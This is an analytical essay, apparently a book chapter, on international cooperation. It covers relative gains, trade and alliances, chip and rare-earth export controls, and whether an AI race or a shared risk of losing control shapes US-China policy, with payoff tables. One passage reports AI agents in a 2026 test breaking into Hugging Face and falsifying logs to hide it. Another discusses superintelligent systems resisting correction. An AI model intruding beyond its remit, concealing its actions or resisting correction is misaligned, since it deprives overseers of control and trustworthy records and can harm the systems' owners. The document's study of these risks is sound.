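With no treaty, each of the ten gets 9.5, and all would be far better off in a full treaty. But if a treaty has four or more members, each gains by leaving, so no more than three will stay. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, report the same limit for the basic model in this literature.

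Kyoto had many more members than the model predicts. The model leaves out that countries differ and that they can reward those that join or penalize those that stay outside. Some of Kyoto's members also had no new limits to meet. The model still explains why broad membership and deep cuts are hard to combine, even among countries with no reason to fear one another.

Comparing how governments treat different partners could help distinguish free-riding from concern about relative gains. Free-riders should hold back no matter who else benefits, while governments worried about relative gains should hold back mainly when rivals benefit. The Senate objected to exempting Mexico and South Korea as well as China, which fits free-riding but also fits a general worry about competition from cheap imports.

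### What separates climate from ozone

Climate policy shows that the absence of Lipson's two obstacles does not make cooperation easy. States must also gain enough from the agreement and have a reason to contribute instead of leaving the cost to others.

Limiting climate change costs much more than protecting the ozone layer, because fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy. These costs make Mearsheimer's point about economic power more relevant, but probably not decisive. If climate rules reduced one country's growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year and left its rival's unchanged, after 30 years its economy would be about 3 percent smaller relative to the rival's than without the rules. By comparison, China's economy grew many times over in a similar period, for reasons that had little to do with climate policy.

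DuPont, ICI and Atochem could all hope to sell substitutes for CFCs, so a treaty offered new business on both sides of the Atlantic. In clean energy, by contrast, China has a much stronger position than any of its competitors, and Colgan and Genovese warn that countries that align with it expose themselves to its control of supply chains.

Governments have responded by protecting their own producers. Andres (2023) points out in *Industrial Policy and Global Public Goods Provision* that they promote low-carbon industries with anti-dumping duties and local-content rules, which make clean technology more expensive. Yet they blame their lack of progress on the cost of cutting emissions. A government concerned only with that cost would welcome cheap solar panels from anywhere. Protection may still bring absolute gains if it lets new producers survive and compete later, a trade-off that Andres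 models. But if one country had made nearly all the CFC substitutes in 1987, the others might have found the Montreal Protocol much harder to accept.

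## Trade, technology and the blurred line between economic and security issues

Mearsheimer refused to separate trade from security because economic gains can pay for weapons. The political scientist Joanne Gowa used the same idea to predict more specifically that countries will trade more freely with allies than with adversaries.

Trade lets each country concentrate on what it makes relatively cheaply. A country that imports cloth instead of weaving it needs fewer workers to clothe its people, and the workers it frees can build warships. Trade can therefore add to military power even if no weapons are traded. Gowa calls this a security externality, the effect of trade or another civilian exchange on the military power of the countries involved. The merchants who buy and sell the cloth have no reason to consider this effect, so a government that does may want to encourage some trade and discourage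 the rest.

Suppose trade raises the incomes of countries A and B by $10 billion each, and each spends a fifth of the increase on its armed forces. If they are allies, their common enemy now faces another $4 billion of arms. If they are enemies, the two increases in arms spending cancel out. A has $8 billion more for civilian use in both cases, but only trade with an ally makes its side stronger. If an enemy gained more than A, or spent a larger share of its gain on arms, the trade would leave A weaker.

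However, an ally may change sides before it has turned its gains into warships. This is more likely in a multipolar system, which has several great powers, than in a bipolar system, where two powers dominate and their allies have fewer alternatives. In the example, A's side gains $4 billion of arms if its ally is certain to stay. If the ally has only a 60 percent chance of staying, the expected gain falls to $2.4 billion, because the ally's arms would cancel out A's own if it changed sides. Gowa therefore expected alliances to affect trade more in a bipolar world.

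### Does trade follow alliances?

In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested these predictions on trade between the major powers over the 80 years from 1905. They used a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries will trade mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Allies traded more than the model estimated, and the difference was larger in the bipolar decades after 1945 than in the multipolar ones before.

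Scholars have only one bipolar period to study, though, and it differed from earlier decades in other ways. The Soviet Union had a planned economy that would probably have traded little with the West even without the Cold War. Most of the Western allies were democracies with market economies, and they were cutting tariffs together.

Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, tried to separate these influences using trade between the major powers from 1907 to 1990. They found that two countries traded more if both were democracies or if they had similar interests, but that alliances generally made no difference, even after accounting for whether the system was bipolar. They later discovered that errors in their computer program had affected the results, and published corrected tables with a slightly modified interpretation. The study gives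 reason to doubt that alliances affect trade, but does not disprove it.

Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, found earlier research on alliances and trade inconsistent and offered an explanation based on defence pacts, whose members promise to fight for one another. Some other alliances promise only neutrality or consultation. A government has much less reason to welcome the growing strength of a partner that has promised only to stay out of a war.

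### A state can answer by arming

A state can benefit from trade even when an enemy gains more from it. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, points out that a state can respond to a stronger rival by spending more on its own forces. If the extra spending is less than its gains from the trade, the state is still better off trading.

Suppose trade brings A $6 billion and its rival B $10 billion, and A matches every dollar that B adds to its military budget.

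| Share of B's gain that goes to arms | Cost to A of matching it | What A keeps of its $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $0.22 billion | $5.78 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 60% | $6 billion | Nothing |
| 80% | $8 billion | It loses $2 billion |

The first row uses the share of world output that went to militaries in 2016. At that rate, one year's trade hardly changes the military balance, and A would be foolish to give up $6 billion to prevent that change. In Powell's model, the change would matter to A only if B also found force worth using.

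Matching can be more expensive than this. If A had to spend $3 to offset each dollar of B's, trade would leave A worse off once B put more than 20 percent of its gain into arms. A can buy tanks to match tanks, but if B obtains a machine that lets it design better missiles, A may need years to develop an equivalent, even with more money. Morrow's argument is therefore strongest when the gain is ordinary income and weakest when it is a technology with direct military uses.

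### A rival that can buy elsewhere

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) argued that security concerns would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, because unequal gains are less dangerous in a multipolar world. Because alliances shift, a state can seldom count on improving its security by cutting trade. He also expected relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and warned that economic conflict can make a threat worse.

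Liberman adds that earlier studies failed to distinguish policies meant to protect a country from policies meant to make it rich. Studies of public opinion can have a similar problem. Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States (*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*) and found that when both countries gain, people want their own to gain more. That preference could come from fear of the other country or simply from wanting to win, but only fear would support Gowa's argument.

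Kim (2022), in *Compound Containment*, examines when a leading power adds economic restrictions to its military measures against a challenger. He argues that it does so only when it can inflict the greater loss, which depends on whether each side can find other trading partners. Suppose that cutting trade costs A $4 billion. B loses $10 billion if it has nowhere else to go, but only $2 billion if other countries replace most of what A used to sell it. Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), then gives these results, with losses counted as negative gains:

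| | A's utility from cutting trade | When A cuts trade |
|---|---|---|
| B has no other partners | −4 + 6k | k above 0.67 |
| B has other partners | −4 − 2k | Never |

When a rival has other trading partners, a government that cares more about relative gains has more reason to keep trading with it. So Mearsheimer's premises can lead to the opposite of the policy people usually associate with them.

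Liberman studied British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, both multipolar periods, and concluded that relative economic gains mattered little in either case. Britain was in a naval race with Germany, but Kim finds that between 1898 and 1914 it mostly did not add economic restrictions to its military measures.

By the late 1920s, the United States had become Japan's largest and most stable oil supplier. Lehmann (2009) argues that it did so to make a new alignment between Japan and Britain less likely. Trade with a possible enemy therefore served a security purpose that Gowa's distinction between allies and adversaries would not account for.

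American policy changed as Japan expanded its war in Asia. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off its oil exports to Japan. Japan had no comparable supplier left. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and in December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Kim counts the American measures of 1939 to 1941 as a case in which a leading power could hurt its challenger more than itself. The measures did hurt Japan, but they also gave its leaders a reason to fight before their fuel ran out, as Liberman's warning would suggest. However, the embargo did not make Japan an enemy, since it had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937.

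Kim's later cases are hard to reconcile with Gowa's argument, because American policy varied while the world remained bipolar, and bipolarity alone cannot explain that variation. The United States combined economic restrictions with military containment of the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1950 and again in Jimmy Carter's last year as president. Ronald Reagan increased military spending but largely did without such restrictions. Moscow's access to other suppliers might explain the difference.

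### How quickly a gain becomes a weapon

Governments at war do not ban all trade with the enemy, which suggests that not all trade helps the enemy's army. Britain traded with its enemies in the First World War until 1 October 1918, less than six weeks before the Armistice, according to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*.

The book *Trade in War* explains why states trade with their enemies during a war by how long the enemy needs to turn a product into military strength. A product that takes two years to strengthen the enemy's military is harmless if the war will end in six months. Governments also weigh the revenue they would lose by stopping the trade, because it supports their own security in the long run.

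| | Enemy can use the gain quickly | Enemy needs a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **Ending the trade costs a lot of revenue** | Trade | Trade |
| **Ending the trade costs little revenue** | Ban | Trade |

Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let its companies sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*. As Britain came to expect a longer war, products that had seemed harmless became dangerous, and the government added more of them to the banned list. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* finds that pressure from domestic groups played only a marginal part.

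In peacetime nobody knows when a war might start, so almost any economic gain could be turned into military power before one does. But when this happens slowly, the other side also has time to arm, which is why Morrow's argument covers most ordinary trade. Governments have more reason to worry about goods that a rival's army can use almost at once and that they cannot quickly match.

### Advanced chips

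The most powerful computer chips are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A company can use them to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model that answers customers' questions, and an army can use the same chips to simulate weapons or analyse satellite images.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. It said that China could use them to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". His statement is a clear example of the concern about relative gains that Grieco described. The belief that AI could give one country a decisive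 lead strengthened that concern.

Sullivan also presented the controls as narrow. In an April 2023 speech quoted by the Munich Security Conference, he described protecting foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence" and said that the restrictions rested on "straightforward national security concerns". On this view, the controls should cover chips but not most trade with China.

The United States has changed the controls several times since. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended them to chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. That summer it agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling such chips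 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, if the US government received 25 percent. He said the sales would support American jobs and still protect national security. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and set conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap on quantity.

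A payment to the US Treasury does not make the H200 less useful to an army. The better security argument for the decision is that Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to keep the United States ahead, though Sullivan had rejected a similar approach in 2022. The H200's military uses and the rivalry with China were the same before and after the decision, but Washington had changed how large a lead it thought it needed and how much it valued the revenue.

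The evidence on what the controls achieved is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, a competitor to leading American models, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. American prosecutors have also described a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which suggests that some banned chips got past the controls and that buyers could not easily replace them. This evidence concerns companies, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much the controls have weakened its armed forces.

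Kim argues that restrictions hurt a challenger most when it has no other suppliers. China could not buy equally good chips elsewhere in 2022, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to make its own. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Lutnick's plan to keep China dependent needed Chinese cooperation, but Beijing wanted to become less dependent.

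### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for cars, wind turbines, fighter aircraft and missiles. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. The Chinese government said it was protecting national security and meeting its duties to prevent the spread of weapons, because the materials have both military and civilian uses.

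In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese material. It said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users.

The controls affected civilian industry first. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped making one of its cars in Chicago for a week. The controls also gave China bargaining power. After the two governments reached a truce in June, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

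Both governments gave national security as their reason and then bargained over the measures. The bargaining doesn't prove that the reason was false, since a government may accept some military risk to avoid a greater economic loss, but it makes their stated reasons a poor guide to which goods are dangerous. Armstrong and Quah (2025) observe that the use of trade as a weapon has led many to see interdependence as a vulnerability, but also that efforts to decouple the American and Chinese economies stalled because of the cost. Liberman's 1996 forecast has therefore failed for advanced chips but not for trade as a whole. He could reply that he was writing about a multipolar world, and that rivalry between two powers much larger than the rest is closer to the conditions in which Gowa expected trade to follow alliances.

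### How governments move the line

Trade becomes more of a security issue when the buyer is a serious rival, can quickly turn the gain into military power, and cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Chips and rare earths show that sorting issues into weapons and commerce is therefore a poor guide to where cooperation will be hard. Selling an H200 chip to a British customer causes little alarm in Washington. Selling soybeans to China also causes little alarm, because China can buy them from Brazil and an army gains almost nothing from them.

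Governments can also change these conditions. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, home to the main makers of advanced chipmaking equipment outside the United States, adopted their own export controls, which left China with fewer alternatives. The United States has tried to create alternatives to Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 its Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If enough new mines and refineries open, China's export licences will give it much less leverage, even though the metals will be just as useful in missiles.

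## The case that AI is a security issue: fear of a decisive lead

The American controls on chips are based on the belief that one country could gain a decisive lead in AI. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. Suppose two rival states promise not to build superintelligence, and one builds it in secret. If that state could then disarm its rival or shut down its rival's armed forces, the state that kept its promise would be unable to retaliate or change course later.

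Both of Lipson's reasons for expecting trouble would then apply in an extreme form. The loss from being cheated would be permanent, and the cheating would be hard to detect, because satellites cannot photograph software as they can missile silos. The threat of later retaliation would not deter even a patient government if a breach was likely enough to leave the victim helpless. Coe and Vaynman's hopeful result about decisive weapons might not apply either, because it assumes the other side usually has time to react.

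All this depends on the factual claim that a lead in AI could grow so large, so quickly, that rivals could no longer respond.

### From a philosopher's book to national strategy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He thought such a lead was most likely if AI improved so fast that the first project to reach superintelligence had no close competitor.

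By 2024 the idea had entered arguments about American policy. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The same year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

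People who share Bostrom's premise have drawn different conclusions about policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly of power. Rendall and colleagues also take a decisive lead seriously, but argue against racing for it because a country that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds.

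### AI that speeds up AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Suppose country A automates its AI research six months before country B. If automation doubles the pace of research, A makes as much progress in those six months as it previously would have in a year. If it makes research ten times faster, A makes five years' worth. A six-month lead could therefore matter little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

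Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. But people still direct that work, and Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such help from fully autonomous research.

Much of the other evidence is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the overall estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many experts have since moved their dates earlier, but they still disagree widely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes two very different forecasts. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every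 economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s.

### Cyber operations

During a test in July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Voice of America reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

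These incidents show that AI agents can get into working systems their operators did not mean them to enter. Disabling a great power's armed forces would be much harder, because an attacker would have to break many military systems at once, including some with no connection to outside networks, and keep them broken long enough to win.

James Fearon considers this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If both sides could hack each other's systems, each would trust its own weapons less and have more reason to avoid starting a war. But if only one side could hack the other and also clear intruders out of its own systems, it might have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

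### Weapons research

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists would quickly develop "superweapons", such as better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They think the ability to keep inventing faster than everyone else would matter more than any one weapon. Other writers worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers.

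These are forecasts, and past cases give them only partial support. AI has greatly improved predictions of how proteins fold, and in such fields solving a computing problem can lead almost directly to a new drug. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances, but it did not enable either country to dominate a great power.

Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of that year. Even if he was right, such attacks suit terrorists better than a state that wants to dominate others, because a state has to keep its own people from catching the disease.

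Mueller also lists manipulating a rival's political system among the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could quickly make most people believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects it to cause more distrust and division instead. He accepts that his argument would fail if an AI could brainwash a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

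### Why a nuclear power is hard to disarm

Fearon doubts that any AI could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. The owner would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of those the rival did use.

If the rival has 100 weapons in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 99.9 percent raises the overall figure to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives. The attacker also has to trust these numbers without ever running a realistic test. The rival can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in the attacker's own country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it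 worried about American missile defences.

Greater wealth and better conventional weapons don't make it safe to invade a country that can still retaliate. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks the first country with AGI would face the same problem with any nuclear rival.

This argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and only to their most important interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army defeat a non-nuclear opponent or seize territory that matters less to a nuclear one. Better targeting could, for example, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal without being decisive. An agreement to limit AI would then be more like the Cold War treaties, which were difficult but sometimes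 possible to reach.

Rendall and colleagues object that superintelligence may do things nobody can foresee, and that a danger is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. That is true, but it doesn't help a government estimate the danger. Fearon also points out that racing makes little sense if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics. No government, including one's own, could be trusted with such power, so the rational policy would be to destroy such research everywhere.

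### Slow armies and short leads

Even with a brilliant weapon design, a country has to fund and build the weapon and train soldiers before its army can use it. Fearon expects these steps to leave rivals time to respond, and Mueller assumes that countries would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely in their armed forces and economies. The delay is likely to be shorter for cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory.

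The lead may also be short. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of Hendrycks and his co-authors, argue that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said after the two countries' September 2026 summit that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Theft may keep the gap small. Brundage reports a finding by RAND researchers that leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state hackers. Developers can also narrow the gap by publishing their models for anyone to run. Brundage expects that only the most advanced models will give attackers much help for a limited period, after which widely available models will be able to do the same.

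Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Copying the leader's model might not close the gap, because a rival would also need enough chips to run it. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that follow the leader, so a country with far more chips could do more research even with the same model.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

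If retaliation would come too late, a state can try to stop the breach before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would sabotage the project, perhaps first in secret, then with open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. Since both sides would anticipate the sabotage, neither should expect to win by racing.

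Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are currently easy targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Sabotage can also deter a state that doesn't know who carried it out, whereas a threat to retaliate works only if the victim can identify the attacker.

If sabotage works, cheating is less likely to leave the other side helpless, so agreements become easier to enforce. For that reason, Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to lead to inspections. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

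Critics question whether the threat of sabotage would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and could push it towards less dangerous methods. David Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If they are wrong, a threat to act once the recursion starts would do little to deter anyone.

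Mueller notes that a state cannot make its AI projects as secure as possible while also reassuring rivals that they could stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. But a government that leaves its projects exposed invites attacks from anyone who wants to slow it down.

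### When belief is enough

Fearon may be right about the weapons, but governments that disagree with him may still refuse to make agreements. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can do. Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that today's leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to start such a war, but think visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change that.

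Fear of a decisive lead can also be a reason to sign an agreement, because a state might lose the race. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning and B has 40 percent, and the winner dominates the loser. Each state values being dominated at −100 and the present balance at 0. An agreement preserves the balance, but each state sees a 10 percent risk that the other will cheat and win, so each values the agreement at −10.

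| Value each state places on dominating the other | What racing is worth to A | What racing is worth to B | Which state prefers the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −60 | Both |
| 50 | −10 | −40 | B (A is indifferent) |
| 100 | 20 | −20 | Only B |

States that only want to avoid domination both prefer the agreement, because each is more likely to lose the race than to be cheated successfully. In the last row, A wants to dominate and expects to win. Even perfect inspection would raise the value of the agreement only to 0, so A would still refuse. The game is then a deadlock because of A's ambition.

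Now suppose that A has this ambition but is unsure whether any lead would be decisive. If it would not be, neither racing nor cheating changes the balance. The agreement saves A 5 units of spending either way, but if a lead would be decisive, A loses 30 units by signing, before counting that saving. A therefore signs only if it thinks the chance that a lead would be decisive is below about 17 percent. An ambitious leader who believes Fearon would probably sign, while one who believes Hendrycks and Khoja probably would not, even with the same rival and technology.

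Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do. She therefore argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage, however, thinks speed leads companies and countries to take dangerous shortcuts. In the example, more information would help only if it showed A that a lead was unlikely to be decisive or that B was more likely to win than A had thought.

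Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, rejects the common view that AI is a coordination problem, in which some set of rules would suit every major power. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and can regulate them itself, so it wants little from other countries on AI. Verification could require access to models and training methods that major powers guard closely, which Leicht thinks makes an AI treaty more like disarmament than like past agreements on civilian technology. Governments are also likely to change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty, and each change could reopen the negotiations.

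Leicht expects narrow agreements after something has gone wrong or once a race has become too expensive. His example of a race that became too expensive is the one that led to the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which Britain signed when it could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

### What Washington and Beijing say about winning

In September 2026 Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. VOA reports that he does not want to share that lead with China. Yet that month the two governments agreed to keep talking about superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. This fits Leicht's forecast of narrow agreements, since it came after the Hugging Face break-in and did not restrict the race itself. McGuire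 thought such limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

China's public language is more restrained. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement reported by The Express Tribune calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public words or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is in such a race.

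Public restraint is weak evidence about secret plans, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Mueller considers it possible that China would be content to let American companies develop the technology first and then copy their work. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into joining one.

The US government has not always acted as if everything depended on winning the AI race. If it were certain that a few months' lead would settle its rivalry with China, it probably would not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips there.

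## The case that AI is a shared danger

A country that wins a race to superintelligence gains power over its rivals only if it can control what it has built, and many AI researchers fear it could not. Training shapes an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. If a system far more capable than people pursued the wrong goal and resisted correction, the United States and China would be equally helpless, whichever of them had built it.

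Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think developers are not on track to solve this problem in time. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They admit that a halt would mean going without useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. But if they are right about the danger, a state that accepts the halt is protecting itself, much as the United States protected its own citizens from skin cancer by limiting CFCs.

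### When racing stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how large the danger has to be for a state to prefer restraint. Winning the race is worth 10 to the state, mutual restraint is worth 3, and loss of control is worth −100. If p is the chance that racing ends in loss of control, racing against a restrained rival is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p. That is more than 3 only if p is below about 6 percent. If loss of control is worth −20 instead, the limit is about 23 percent.

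Two governments with different estimates therefore face different games. Suppose the loss is 100 and being dominated by the winner is worth −10. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and p stays the same.

| Estimated chance of losing control (p) | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Game | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | −3 | −12.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
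| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | Stag hunt | 69% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | Stag hunt | 35% |

A government that puts the risk at 3 percent will race no matter what its rival does. If the rival puts the risk at 10 percent but knows the first government will race, it will race too. So the more worried government can't act on its fear until the other government shares it.

Grieco's k makes racing more attractive, because it raises the value of winning without making loss of control any worse, since that outcome leaves no gap between the two states. With k at 1, winning is worth 10 + 20 = 30, because the loser is 20 behind. Racing against a restrained rival then pays at any risk below about 21 percent, compared with 6 percent when k is 0. The states that care most about relative gains will therefore run the greatest risk of a disaster that ruins both.

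### Changing the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the game that advocates of racing have in mind. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then change the payoffs in three steps:

| | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Both racing | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
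| Advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race raises the risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. The second row includes the danger of a race but is still a prisoner's dilemma, and in the third row a state still has nothing to lose by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add benefits that states get only by cooperating, such as shared safety rules.

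They also understate their case. They lower the value of racing when both states race, because that is dangerous, but a state racing alone could lose control of its AI too. They argue that solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of several dangers. The winner could still misuse its power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the other state from winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In the earlier example, with p at 10 percent, holding back alone is worth −19, so joining the race is the better choice unless it raises the risk above 19 percent. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may convince the other that it must race too.

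### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when pausing would serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both states by C. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused.

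The result also depends on which state is ahead and how uncertain the states are about what building superintelligence would take. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty. If one state pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing as well is worth 0.5, which is better if C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

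Roussel and colleagues call the possible results four strategic worlds. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Subversion" only the leader pauses, and in "Safe Harmony" both do. Their formulas give these ranges for C:

| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, little uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
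| The same with twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| Level states, W = 0.7, little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Leader 90% likely to win an equal contest, W = 1, little uncertainty | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

The last row complicates the American aim of keeping the largest possible lead. A leader that will probably win anyway can be careful, but a state far behind has little chance of winning unless it takes more risks.

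Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction will put C far above these thresholds. But the thresholds are low partly because of the assumed 15 percent risk. If a government thought the risk was 1 percent but expected racing to improve its chances just as much, it would join a rival's pause only if C were above about 38 in the first row. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys of researchers and acknowledge that median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 percent.

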